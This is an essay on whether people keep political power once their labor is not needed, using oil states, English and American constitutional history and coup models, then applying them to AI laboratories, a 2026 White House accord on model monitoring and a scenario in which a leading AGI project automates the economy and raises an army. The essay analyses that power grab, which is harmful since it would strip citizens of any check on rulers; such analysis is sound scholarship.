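Kuwait is the best case against a simple version of the theory, because its ruler granted an elected parliament after oil had already made him rich.

Before oil, Kuwait's ruling Al Sabah family depended on merchants who owned the pearling fleet and the trading ships. Around 1910, several leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain to protest new taxes, and the ruler had to coax them back. In 1938, the merchant families elected a council of 14 members, which drafted a basic law and tried to take control of the public finances, including the oil company's payments. The ruler dissolved the council within six months.

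Kuwait began exporting oil on a large scale in 1946, and the ruling family no longer needed the merchants' money. The state bought land from the merchants at inflated prices and protected their businesses from foreign competition, and most of them stayed out of politics. Jill Crystal, whose study Ross cites, found that oil had made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants, as the theory predicts.

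Britain ended its protectorate over Kuwait on 19 June 1961. Six days later the Iraqi leader, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed the country as part of Iraq. Several thousand British troops landed at the start of July, and an Arab League force replaced them that autumn. In December, Kuwaiti men elected 20 members of a constituent assembly, in which government ministers also sat. The emir, Abdullah al-Salim, approved the assembly's constitution in November 1962, and voters elected the 50 members of the first National Assembly in January 1963.

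Every party to the bargain gained something. The Al Sabah kept the throne, and the emir kept the right to appoint the prime minister and to dissolve the assembly, though he then had to hold an election within two months. Elected members could reject laws, question ministers and vote individual ministers out of office. Merchants regained some of the influence they had lost in 1938 and kept their commercial privileges. Male citizens got the vote as well as free schooling and health care. Women could not vote until 2005, and the foreigners who made up about half of the population got no political rights.

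The emir needed Kuwaitis to say that they wanted a state of their own, and other governments to believe them, even though he did not need his subjects' taxes and Britain supplied most of the soldiers. Michael Herb argues in *The Wages of Oil* (2014) that the Iraqi threat explains why Kuwait got a strong parliament when Qatar and the United Arab Emirates did not. Bahrain, which Iran had claimed until 1970, offers some support because it adopted a similar constitution in 1973. But Abdullah al-Salim had presided over the merchants' council in 1938, long before he became emir, so he may simply have favoured a parliament more than his relatives did.

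Later events fit the threat explanation better. Emirs suspended the assembly from 1976 to 1981 and again in 1986. In August 1990 Iraq invaded, and that October the exiled emir met leading Kuwaitis in Saudi Arabia and promised to restore the constitution in return for their support. He held elections in 1992, after an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out.

In May 2024, more than twenty years after Saddam Hussein's fall, Kuwait's new emir suspended the assembly for up to four years. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had acquired it by marriage. This is another example of the commitment problem, though for about sixty years the assembly had returned after each suspension. People whose labor nobody needs can gain a share of power because of an outside threat, but they may not keep it after the threat is gone.

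### Citizens without work, workers without rights

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, also likens AI revenue to oil income. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is badly wrong about Oman, where deaths before the age of five fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Saudis, too, have free health care and schooling, and a large share of those with jobs work for the state.

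Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog (2023) compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each country had had a single ruler since the 1970s. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, most people stayed very poor, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats to the regime. When Oman's sultan came to power, the Marxist government of neighbouring South Yemen was supporting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and he spent heavily to win people over.

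Rulers who don't need their people's work may give them a great deal or almost nothing. They also seem to give more when they fear unrest. During the Arab uprisings of early 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about 130 billion dollars of extra spending on housing, wages and benefits. It also banned demonstrations and sent troops to help Bahrain's king suppress protests. The Saudi government did not create an elected legislature, much as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect if the rulers thought the threat might return.

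Foreigners do most of the work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, they make up nearly nine in ten residents and an even larger share of the workforce. They build the towers, drive the buses, care for the children and staff many of the hospitals. Under the sponsorship system (*kafala*), a worker's right to stay depends on an employer, who has often been able to stop him from changing jobs. Most foreign workers cannot become citizens or form independent unions, and the police can deport a strike leader within days.

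These economies would stop if all their migrant workers left, but recruiters in South Asia can quickly replace those who refuse to work. When Bangladeshi cleaners in Kuwait struck over pay in July 2008, the government deported hundreds of them. It also set a minimum wage of 40 dinars a month, about 150 dollars, for cleaners on government contracts. The strikers won higher pay for the workers who remained, but no political rights.

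Qatar did more, though mainly under outside pressure. After unions complained to the International Labour Organization, and with the 2022 World Cup drawing attention to its building sites, it let most workers leave the country or change jobs without their employer's permission, and introduced a minimum wage. How well it enforces these rules is disputed.

Citizens of the Gulf states live well although the oil industry needs few of them, while the migrants who keep these countries running have few rights. This counts against the idea that rulers look after people only for the sake of their labor. But the generosity depends on conditions that might not hold elsewhere. Qatar has only a few hundred thousand citizens to share its gas revenue, and it keeps the number small by refusing citizenship to nearly everyone else. A government with 300 million citizens would need far more income to be as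 generous, and it could not deport those whose labor it no longer needed.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway had a constitution by 1814, and all men could vote from 1898 and all women from 1913. Parties were therefore already competing for votes when drillers found the huge Ekofisk oil field in 1969 and parliament decided what to do with the money. Parliament created a state oil company in 1972 and taxed private producers heavily. Since 1996 the government has put its surplus into a fund that invests abroad and is now worth about two trillion dollars. Under a rule first adopted in 2001, governments should over time spend only the fund's expected return, currently estimated at 3 percent a year, although they can spend more in a recession.

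Norway is weaker evidence than it seems that good institutions are enough on their own. Most working-age Norwegians have jobs, and they pay income tax and a 25 percent sales tax on most goods. Norway's oil fund covers roughly a quarter of the state's budget. Norwegians have kept most of their leverage as workers and taxpayers along with their votes, so their case doesn't show whether votes would be enough without that leverage.

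Alaska went further in relieving its people of taxes. The state owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, where companies discovered North America's largest oil field in 1968. A year later it sold drilling rights there for $900 million, several times its annual budget. The legislature spent the money within a few years, and many Alaskans thought much of it had been wasted. A pipeline was about to bring in far more, and Governor Jay Hammond and his allies wanted to put some of that revenue where future legislators could not spend it.

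Alaska created its Permanent Fund by constitutional amendment because a later legislature could repeal an ordinary law, and because the state's constitution barred it from reserving revenue for a particular purpose. The amendment needed the support of two thirds of each house and a majority of voters, who approved it by about two to one in November 1976. It requires the state to put at least 25 percent of its mineral royalties and lease payments into the fund, and to use the principal only for investments that produce income. It does not cover the production taxes that oil companies also pay.

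The amendment protects the fund's principal but does not guarantee anyone a payment. It sends the fund's income to the state's general budget unless the legislature decides otherwise. An ordinary law provides for the yearly dividend to every resident, which Hammond hoped would give Alaskans a reason to defend the fund. The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and paid the first dividend, of 1,000 dollars, in 1982.

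In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 percent of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. But oil revenue fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that he could, because the legislature has to approve the dividend every year like other spending. The 2025 dividend was 1,000 dollars, the same as the first one, but after inflation it was worth less than a third as much.

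Nobody has spent the principal of Alaska's oil fund in almost fifty years, so a constitutional rule can protect public wealth for a long time even when the government doesn't tax wages. The fund's dividend, which the rule left to ordinary politics, has shrunk. Alaskans could still vote out the politicians responsible, and those politicians could not cancel the election, partly because Alaska belongs to a larger country with its own courts and army. A national government that controlled both the fund and the army would face no such outside check.

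### Where AI differs from oil

Oil states still depend on some skilled workers. When Iran's oil workers struck in the autumn of 1978, production fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million. The Shah lost his main source of income as well as control of the streets, and he left the country in January 1979. The strikers were a tiny part of the population, as the last workers in an automated economy would be.

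Venezuela's oil staff tried something similar in December 2002 to force out the elected president, Hugo Chávez. They also cut production drastically, but Chávez held on for two months, dismissed about 18,000 of them and restarted the wells with the rest. Full automation would remove even this chance to bargain.

Oil states also need customers. Kuwait can ignore its citizens' wages because people in Japan and Korea earn enough to buy its oil. But foreign governments can refuse to buy, as most did with Iraq after 1990. If only one country automated, its rulers could also sell abroad, and they would have to care what the buyers thought. If every country automated, there would be no wage-earning customers elsewhere to replace those at home. Owners could still trade energy, land and machines with one another, but a boycott by ordinary consumers would do them little harm.

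Small oil states also need protectors, and Kuwait has twice survived because foreign troops came. A protector can ask for reforms. American officials urged the emir to restore the assembly after 1991, but the United States has protected Saudi Arabia for decades without insisting on elections. A country with a strong automated army would have less need to agree to a protector's requests.

AI is also easier for its owners to move than an oil field. An oil field stays where it is, so a government can seize it, as many did in the 1970s. Irwin and colleagues point out that AI companies can shift their profits on paper to countries with low taxes, as other multinationals do. A government that lost its tax revenue from wages might therefore struggle to replace it. It would depend on a few companies for revenue, as most oil states did before nationalization, and would have to bargain with them whether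 or not it still had to bargain with its citizens.

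## Bargains among rival elites

A government that drew its revenue from a few AI companies would have to bargain with them even if it could ignore everybody else. Elites have bargained with one another for centuries, and many of the limits on government that ordinary people now rely on began as protection for one rich or armed group against another. If those groups won the limits without the leverage that comes from supplying labor, the limits could survive automation.

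Several theories explain why an elite might share power even when it does not fear a revolt. In each, people outside the ruler's circle can give or withhold something the ruler wants. Whether a theory still applies under full automation depends on whether machines can supply that thing.

### Lenders and the English crown

In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying about £1.3 million that he had borrowed, mostly from London's goldsmith-bankers, and nobody could make him pay. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that this freedom to default was expensive for English kings, because lenders charge for the risk. A lender who sees a 10 percent chance of losing everything within the year has to charge almost 17 percent interest to expect the same return as from a safe loan at 5 percent.

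In 1688 six nobles and a bishop invited William of Orange, the leading figure in the Dutch Republic, to intervene against James II. William landed with an army, many of James's officers deserted, and James fled to France. William and his wife Mary took the throne in 1689, and that year's Bill of Rights barred monarchs from suspending laws, raising taxes or keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent.

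A king could have ignored that document too. North and Weingast think the limits held because they were self-enforcing, meaning that each side did better by keeping them than by breaking them. William was fighting a costly war with France and had to keep asking Parliament for money. Parliament gave him far more than it had given earlier kings because it now had a say in how he spent it. He also knew that Parliament's supporters had removed two kings in forty years. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent by the end of the 1730s.

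Later research has weakened this account. Gregory Clark found that returns on land and private loans barely changed around 1688, so the settlement probably did little to make private property safer. David Stasavage found that the government borrowed at lower interest rates when the Whigs, who had closer ties to lenders, were in power. If he is right, Parliament reassured lenders only when their allies controlled it.

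The lenders could bargain with the ruler without strikes or riots. Taxes that ordinary people paid on beer and salt covered much of the interest, but income from machines could also cover it. The bargain does depend on the ruler having to borrow, and a ruler whose machines already build both his weapons and more machines might never need a loan.

### Parties that gain from new voters

In *Partisan Competition, Growth, and the Franchise* (2005), Humberto Llavador and Robert Oxoby divide the elite into landowners and industrialists. The governing group widens the franchise if it expects the new voters to support it. For example, industrialists who govern with 52 of 100 votes might enfranchise 50 urban workers, 40 of whom would support them. This would give them a much safer majority of 92 votes out of 150.

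Britain's second Reform Act, in 1867, partly fits this theory. After defeating a Liberal reform bill, the Conservatives took up reform themselves as a minority government. They accepted amendments that went further than the Liberals had proposed and roughly doubled the electorate, but lost the next election. Demonstrators had also broken into Hyde Park in 1866, so party rivalry was not the only pressure for reform.

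Workers in this theory side with the industrialists because industry employs them, so they too gain when it grows. They don't have to threaten anyone. A party of AI owners could not count on support from people its machines had replaced. It would have to offer them something other than jobs, such as a share of the profits.

Lizzeri and Persico explain why voters might want to dilute their own votes by letting more people vote. In a simple version of their argument, a government has 100 units to spend and 100 people can vote. It can build sewers worth 1.5 units to every person, or hand out the money as jobs and favours. A party that promises sewers loses to one that promises 51 voters almost 2 units each, so voters get patronage, worth an average of 1 unit. If 1,000 people can vote, patronage would give a bare majority of 501 only 0.2 units each, so the party that promises sewers wins. The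 original 100 voters then get 1.5 units each instead of an average of 1. The 51 favoured voters would object, so the argument works best when voters cannot tell who will be favoured next.

This works only if the elite wants the same public goods as everyone else. In nineteenth-century cities it often did, because cholera could spread to rich districts. An elite with its own water supply would care less about sewers, but it would still want protection from pandemics and dangerous AI, which it can't easily buy for itself alone.

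### Owners who fear the state, and politicians who fear defeat

Ben Ansell and David Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), argue that new owners of wealth have usually feared the state more than the poor. A merchant or factory owner without political power can lose his property to a ruler's taxes or confiscations, so he wants a parliament that can block them. In a mostly rural country, the rise of such people makes incomes more unequal because their incomes grow faster than those of the peasants. Unequal landholding, by contrast, is a sign of an old elite that already controls the state and does not want to share power.

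Their data, which go back to 1820, fit this. Countries with more unequal incomes were more likely to become democratic, and countries with more unequal landholding were less likely. The first result is hard to reconcile with the idea that inequality makes elites resist extending the vote because they fear redistribution. But the nineteenth-century income figures are rough reconstructions, and the same industrial growth that enriched factory owners also crowded workers into cities, where revolt was easier.

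The owners of AI companies are in some ways a rising group of this kind. Their fortunes are new, and a government could try to seize them, although some assets would be easier to seize than others. The owners might therefore support strong courts and limits on presidents. They would have less reason to support votes for people without property, which many nineteenth-century industrialists opposed. They would also have no reason to limit a state they controlled themselves.

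Politicians can also limit the state because they expect to lose control of it. Tom Ginsburg calls this insurance in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). Suppose a strong court leaves the governing party 10 units worse off by blocking some of its plans and leaves the opposition 30 units better off by protecting it. A party then wants the court if it thinks its chance of losing power is above 25 percent.

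South Korea's parties negotiated a new constitution in 1987, when several candidates had a real chance of becoming president (the winner got 37 percent of the vote). They created a strong constitutional court, which has since removed two presidents, in 2017 and 2025. In Mongolia, where the former communists expected to keep winning, negotiators settled on a weaker court, whose initial rulings parliament could refuse to accept. Mass protests had forced South Korea's government into the talks, but the parties' uncertainty about the next election explains the court. Automation would not affect this mechanism unless it helped one party predict or control who wins.

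### Philadelphia, 1787

The convention that wrote the United States Constitution in the summer of 1787 involved several of these motives at once. Fifty-five delegates attended, from every state except Rhode Island. Most were lawyers, merchants or planters, and about 25 owned slaves. They met in secret, and each state's delegation had one vote.

The existing Congress could not tax. It asked the states for money, mostly didn't get it, and had fallen behind on its war debts. Creditors wanted a government that could pay them, and merchants wanted one that could regulate trade. To create that government, they needed the agreement of states that could refuse to join.

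| Group | What it gained | What it accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small states | Equal votes in the Senate, which no amendment can take from a state without its consent | Seats in the House by population |
| Slaveholding states | Three fifths of enslaved people counted towards House seats; no federal ban on importing slaves before 1808; the return of people who escaped | Trade laws by simple majority |
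| Public creditors | A Congress that could tax, and recognition of existing debts | No guarantee of payment in full |

Delaware had less than a twelfth of Virginia's population. Its delegate Gunning Bedford warned the Constitutional Convention on 30 June 1787 that the small states might look for a foreign ally if the large ones tried to dominate them. On 16 July the convention accepted equal votes in the Senate by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said their states would not join a union that could end the slave trade immediately. New England delegates agreed to protect the trade for twenty years, and most of South Carolina's delegates dropped their demand that trade laws require a two-thirds majority.

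The delegates had popular unrest in mind. In August 1786, indebted farmers in western Massachusetts began closing courts to stop creditors from seizing their farms. The following January, men led by Daniel Shays, a former army captain, marched on the arsenal at Springfield, where the militia fired cannon and killed four of them. Congress could not afford an army, so Boston merchants helped pay for the one that ended the rebellion.

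Shays' Rebellion helped persuade hesitant politicians to take part in the Constitutional Convention, but it probably did not start the process. A meeting at Annapolis about trade had called for the convention in September 1786, when the unrest had barely begun. The delegates responded to the rebellion by making another one harder. They let Congress raise an army and call out the militia against insurrections, and they banned the states from issuing paper money, which many debtors wanted. The farmers got more from Massachusetts voters, who in spring 1787 replaced the governor with one who pardoned most of the rebels.

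Charles Beard argued in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* (1913) that the delegates also wrote the rules to suit their own fortunes. He found that Treasury records listed at least 40 of the 55 as holders of public debt. Forrest McDonald showed in 1958 that the delegates did not divide neatly into the economic camps Beard described. Elbridge Gerry, for example, was one of the largest holders but refused to sign the Constitution.

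Robert McGuire's *To Form a More Perfect Union* (2003) makes a more modest case with statistics. McGuire analysed votes on 16 questions and found that slaveholders were less likely than otherwise similar delegates to support a stronger central government. The official record gave only each state's vote on these questions, so he had to infer individual votes from James Madison's notes and other papers, which leaves room for error. When the states later held conventions to ratify the Constitution, merchants and creditors were more likely to vote for it and debtors less likely. Self-interest probably influenced particular clauses without dictating the whole document.

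### What outsiders gained

People outside the convention gained most where the delegates needed their agreement. The Constitution could take effect only after elected conventions in nine states ratified it, and some of the votes were close. In Massachusetts, supporters recommended amendments to win over doubters, and the state ratified by 187 to 168. The Bill of Rights followed in 1791.

Rights also spread because elites wrote them in general terms. A politician who fears arbitrary arrest does not know who will be in power next year, so he wants a rule that protects anyone accused of a crime. A rule that covers only his friends is difficult to write, and outsiders may later claim the protection of the general one.

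Sometimes a faction brought in outsiders to help it win, but it could later take away what it had given them. New Jersey let women with property vote after 1776. In 1807 its legislature took the vote from them and from Black men, partly because of party rivalry.

Groups stayed excluded longest where the bargain itself excluded them. After the first census, the slave states had 47 of the 105 seats in the U.S. House, compared with about 33 if only free people had counted. They used those seats to defend slavery, which ended only after a civil war. England's settlement of 1689 relaxed the laws against Protestant dissenters but kept Catholics out of Parliament until 1829, when the government feared civil war in Ireland. Parliament passed the Reform Act three years later, amid more unrest. Elites could create a parliament or a court even when workers had no leverage, but excluded groups often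 had to pose some threat of their own to be included.

### Who could limit whom in AI

AI laboratories compete with one another but also depend on other powerful groups. They need chips, many of them from Nvidia, and data centres, which they often rent. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, mentions one laboratory that has committed to spending 250 billion dollars with a single cloud provider. That provider could cut the laboratory off, but it would lose an enormous customer. Governments can block exports, cancel contracts or, in an emergency, take over a company. Armed forces want the laboratories' systems, but officers could refuse to use them against other members of the elite.

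The companies have leverage too. Carvalho warns that they could launch the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country the AI its economy runs on, which would give owners a power that once belonged to workers. In the extreme scenario he explores, security concerns also turn the largest companies into partners of the state, which would merge two of the groups that might have checked each other.

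Rivals can enforce a limit without trusting each other, but this depends as much on inspection as on the penalty for cheating. Suppose three laboratories each earn 30 units a year while all keep to a safety limit. One that secretly breaks it earns 50 a year until the others find out. The others then abandon the limit too, and in the resulting race each laboratory earns 20 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, cheating is worth the equivalent of 23 a year if the others notice after one year and 28 if they notice after three, so all three keep to the limit. If they take four years to notice, cheating is worth slightly more than 30, and the agreement collapses.

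The political economist Andrew Hall applies the same reasoning to real companies in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). He says Anthropic's "constitution" for its model Claude is not really a constitution, because the company interprets, enforces and can rewrite it. He wants companies to accept outside bodies they cannot dismiss, and suggests starting with a board of five to seven people who could delay a release by 90 days. A company afraid of falling behind could promise to accept outside review once its main rivals do the same.

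Such a promise makes it safer to go first, although every company could still wait for the others. The outside body also needs broad enough powers. Hall, who has worked on oversight at Meta, cites the company's Oversight Board as an example of enforcement without a government. Stanger cites it as a failure, because in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote Meta's speech rules without consulting the board. The board could overrule Meta on individual posts, but Meta had kept control of the rules.

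Hall thinks strong outside checks might help a company attract researchers and investors, as Parliament's powers helped England borrow. The comparison is doubtful for investors. English lenders liked Parliament's powers because those powers made repayment more likely, but a board that can delay a product may reduce investors' chances of being repaid.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its main terms. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, to have an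 internal team check that the monitoring works, and to bring in an independent auditor. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

The Accord is a weak basis for rivals to limit one another. Each company picks its own auditor, and the Accord does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the missing definition a critical gap, though her firm sells such audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules. The auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, so competitors have no reliable way to learn that the company has broken its promise, and the Accord sets no penalty if it has.

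The administration has since added deadlines. Its AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also promised to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have board committees review compliance by then. The deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the companies still decide what their standards require.

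Stronger enforcement would probably have to come from outside the Accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions new California laws for validating AI auditors and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would address similar issues. The Accord says only that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time".

Existing law may also hinder bargains between AI companies. In September, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. They say the coordination began with a statement that senior employees of several laboratories signed in July, but mostly took place on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and leaders of the other three publicly agreed. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic,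 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself but argue that a joint slowdown gives customers less for their money. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing legal exemptions only partially protect such agreements.

The subscribers have a point, because companies that can detect and punish a breach of a safety limit could use the same methods to keep prices high. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least permit them. Either step would reduce the legal risk, but customers and the public would still need a way to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

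Outsiders have had even less say in a separate arrangement, created by an executive order of 2 June, that lets the government examine new models before release. Officials privately showed the detailed framework to a few companies and, according to Stanger, will not publish it. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the president to publish it. The delegates at Philadelphia also met in secret, but they published their draft constitution, and elected conventions could reject it.

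### When one leader no longer needs the others

Self-enforcing limits work only while rivals can still retaliate. In the example with three laboratories, suppose cheating also brings some chance of a permanent lead, worth 90 units a year because the winner takes everyone's share. Even if the others would notice after one year, a laboratory gains more by cheating than by complying once that chance is above about 11 percent. Each laboratory can also see that the others face the same temptation, so it has a reason to cheat first.

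A lead of this kind could come from AI that speeds up its own improvement. If capability doubles once a year, a laboratory 12 weeks ahead has systems about 17 percent more capable than its rival's. If capability doubles every two weeks, the laboratory's systems are 64 times as capable. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might then automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and prevent anyone else from catching up. The project would not need lenders, new voters or allies. Kuwait's merchants similarly lost much of their influence when oil revenue replaced their money.

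Forethought says the evidence cannot rule this out. Progress might instead hit bottlenecks, or competitors might soon catch up. A private company would also struggle to keep such a lead, because its government could monitor the company and take it over. The main obstacle for a government project would be other countries, which might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment.

For this reason, Forethought tentatively favours a joint project run by several democracies. Fewer strong rivals would remain outside it, but its members could restrain one another. They would have fixed voting shares, so that no country could gain votes by rapidly increasing its human or digital population. Forethought acknowledges that the shares could become badly disproportionate over time. In the US Senate, for example, California and Wyoming each have two votes, though California now has more than 60 times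 as many people.

The founding agreement would be temporary, with a date for renegotiation, like the 1964 agreement for the satellite consortium Intelsat. But a member that hosts the machines and no longer needs its partners by that date would have little reason to give them a fair deal. The partners would be safer if they settled their permanent rights earlier and kept control of some of the hardware, so that the host could not run the system without them.

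## Concessions without a threat, and votes already held

The labourers who rioted in 1830 had never had the vote. Most adults in today's democracies already have it, so under full automation they would only have to keep it. That is an advantage because an elite can refuse a concession by doing nothing, but to take the vote back it has to close a parliament, rig a count or strike names off the register, and it needs officials, judges and police to cooperate.

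Legal power can also last when its holders have little actual power. A shareholder who could not run the factory still gets her dividend because courts and police enforce her claim. Voters depend on the same courts and police, so owners who helped destroy the rule of law would put their own property at risk unless they controlled the army.

### Taking the vote back

French workers got the vote after a revolution in 1848 but soon lost most of its benefit. In May 1850, conservatives in the assembly imposed a residence rule that took the vote from about three million of nearly ten million voters. The elected president, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, seized power in December 1851. He gave all men the vote again, but the parliament they elected had little power.

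Karl Marx concluded that capitalists would always abandon democracy once workers could use it against property. Przeworski (2004), in *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy*, points out that Marx was wrong, since workers' parties in several countries governed for long periods without confiscating property. The parties feared driving owners to support a dictatorship, and their members' future wages depended on owners continuing to invest.

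In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson add this danger to their account of the franchise by letting the elite stage a coup. A coup ends redistribution but destroys part of that year's income. Elites are most tempted in a recession, when there is less income to lose. Voters can try to prevent a coup by cutting taxes, but they can't commit to keeping them low after the recession ends.

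The outcome depends largely on inequality. In a fairly equal country, the elite loses little under democracy, so a coup is never worthwhile and voters can set whatever tax they like. In a more unequal one, voters have to cut taxes in every recession to prevent a coup. If inequality is higher still, even a tax of zero won't be enough, because the elite expects taxes to rise again later. The country then swings between democracy and elite rule, as Argentina did after 1912, with coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

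In the model, democracy returns after a coup because the next recession brings a threat of revolution. Automated police could remove that threat and make the coup permanent. In the example economy of 100 units, the elite gains 30 units a year by ending democracy. With the same discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth about 158 units today if there is a one in ten chance each year that the elite will have to give the vote back, and 300 if it never has to.

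People can also reduce what the elite gains from a coup by striking, working slowly or emigrating afterwards. Suppose a coup is certain to succeed but permanently reduces output. Before wages collapse, the elite has 60 units without democracy and 30 with it, so it benefits from a coup unless the coup destroys at least half of output. After wages collapse, the elite has 95 units without democracy and 44 with it. Its gain from a coup, before any lost output, grows from 30 units to 51, but the loss needed to deter it rises only from 50 percent of output to 54 percent.

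If the loss would be smaller than that, voters can still prevent a coup by choosing a lower tax.

| Output lost after a coup | Highest tax that prevents a coup, before automation | Highest tax that prevents a coup, after wages collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 56 percent |
| 40 percent | 48 percent | 45 percent |
| 10 percent | 12 percent | 11 percent |
| None | 0 | 0 |

In this example, automation endangers democracy much more by reducing the economic damage a coup would do than by increasing what the elite would gain from one. If people can shut down half the economy in response to a coup, they can tax the elite almost as much as they like. If the machines would run just as well after a coup, people can keep their votes only by not using them to tax the elite.

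Such a democracy might be quite stable. Acemoglu and Robinson find that voters' promises of low taxes are more credible when recessions are frequent, because the threat of a coup keeps returning. An elite with a permanently obedient army could threaten a coup every year, so it could trust that taxes would stay low. Elections could continue without any serious party daring to propose a higher tax.

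Owners also have reason to hesitate because the soldiers who carry out a coup may turn on them. Przeworski notes that by the mid-1970s parts of Brazilian business feared the military government's plans to expand the state, and viewed democracy much more favourably than they had when the army took power in 1964. Owners who commanded their own machines would not need to trust generals, though they would still have to worry about one another.

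Acemoglu and Robinson suggest making democracy safer by spreading land and education more equally, since voters in a more equal society want lower taxes. But an elite that sees such a reform coming may back a coup to prevent it, as Acemoglu and Robinson think happened in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. A government that announced a plan to redistribute ownership of the machines would run the same risk.

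### Why rich democracies have lasted

Rich democracies have rarely become dictatorships. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, followed 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 and recorded when democracies gave way to dictatorships. The table groups their results by income per person in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Income per person | Years of democracy observed | Collapses | Yearly risk |
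| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% |
| $4,001–7,000 | 341 | 4 | 1.2% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina's in 1976, with a per capita income of $6,055. Przeworski extended the data to 1999 and found that 35 democracies had spent a total of about 1,000 years above that income without collapsing. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, none in a country with a per capita income above $10,000.

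Przeworski writes that above this level democracy "lasts forever", but the data can't show that. A record of no collapses in 1,000 years is consistent with a true risk of up to about 0.3 percent a year, or 14 percent over 50 years.

His explanation is that people in rich countries have too much at stake to risk a fight over dictatorship. In *Democracy as an equilibrium*, Przeworski (2005) models this with parties that propose how to redistribute income, see who won the election, and then accept the result or fight. He finds that a rich country can redistribute more than a poor one without endangering its democracy.

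In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, a country's wealth makes no difference by itself. If everyone's income doubles, a coup brings twice the gain at twice the cost. Boix gives a reason to expect otherwise: extra money matters less to people who already have a lot of it, so wealthy people in a rich country mind taxes less.

Something else may also cause the link between income and democracy. *Income and Democracy* (2009) compares each country with itself over time, for example by testing whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it grows richer, and finds that the link disappears. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* reports the same for the link between income and the risk of losing democracy. Some countries may have become both rich and democratic for reasons much further back in their history. *Level of Development and Democracy* also shows that democracy faltered in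 Latin America between 1945 and 1996 despite fairly high incomes.

*Income and the eventual rise of democracy* (Debowicz et al., 2025) offers a partial reconciliation. In data from 1960 to 2010, rising income reduces political liberties in poor countries and increases them in rich ones, so an average over all countries could hide both effects. In the paper's theory, people divide their time between paid work and political activism. When wages rise, poor people work more and richer people value their rights more. Under full automation, people would have plenty of time for activism, but there would be no wages to start this process.

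The biggest difficulty in applying this record to an automated economy is that every rich democracy so far has needed its people to work. Przeworski and Limongi also left out six countries that got at least half of their income from oil. Those countries might have shown whether wealth protects democracy when most people do little to produce it. If rich democracies last because comfortable people avoid dangerous fights, automation need not harm them as long as most people stay comfortable. But if they last because a coup would wreck an economy that depends on millions of skilled workers, their past survival is weak evidence that they would survive automation.

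Democracies can also decay without a coup. In 2010, when Hungary was much richer than Argentina had been in 1976, Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in parliament. It rewrote the constitution and the election law, and its allies bought up much of the press. By 2020 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, no longer classed Hungary as a democracy, although opposition parties could still contest elections.

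It is unclear how common this has become. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade, and that the experts who rate countries may have grown more pessimistic. Even so, Hungary is a better guide than Argentina to how an elite might weaken voters who no longer have leverage, because the elite could let everyone keep voting while making sure the result rarely mattered.

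### Boix's case for optimism

Boix expects AI to increase inequality in rich democracies, which will make owners more afraid that voters will take their wealth. But he also expects incomes to rise, and owners can easily move software and know-how abroad, so they will have less reason for that fear.

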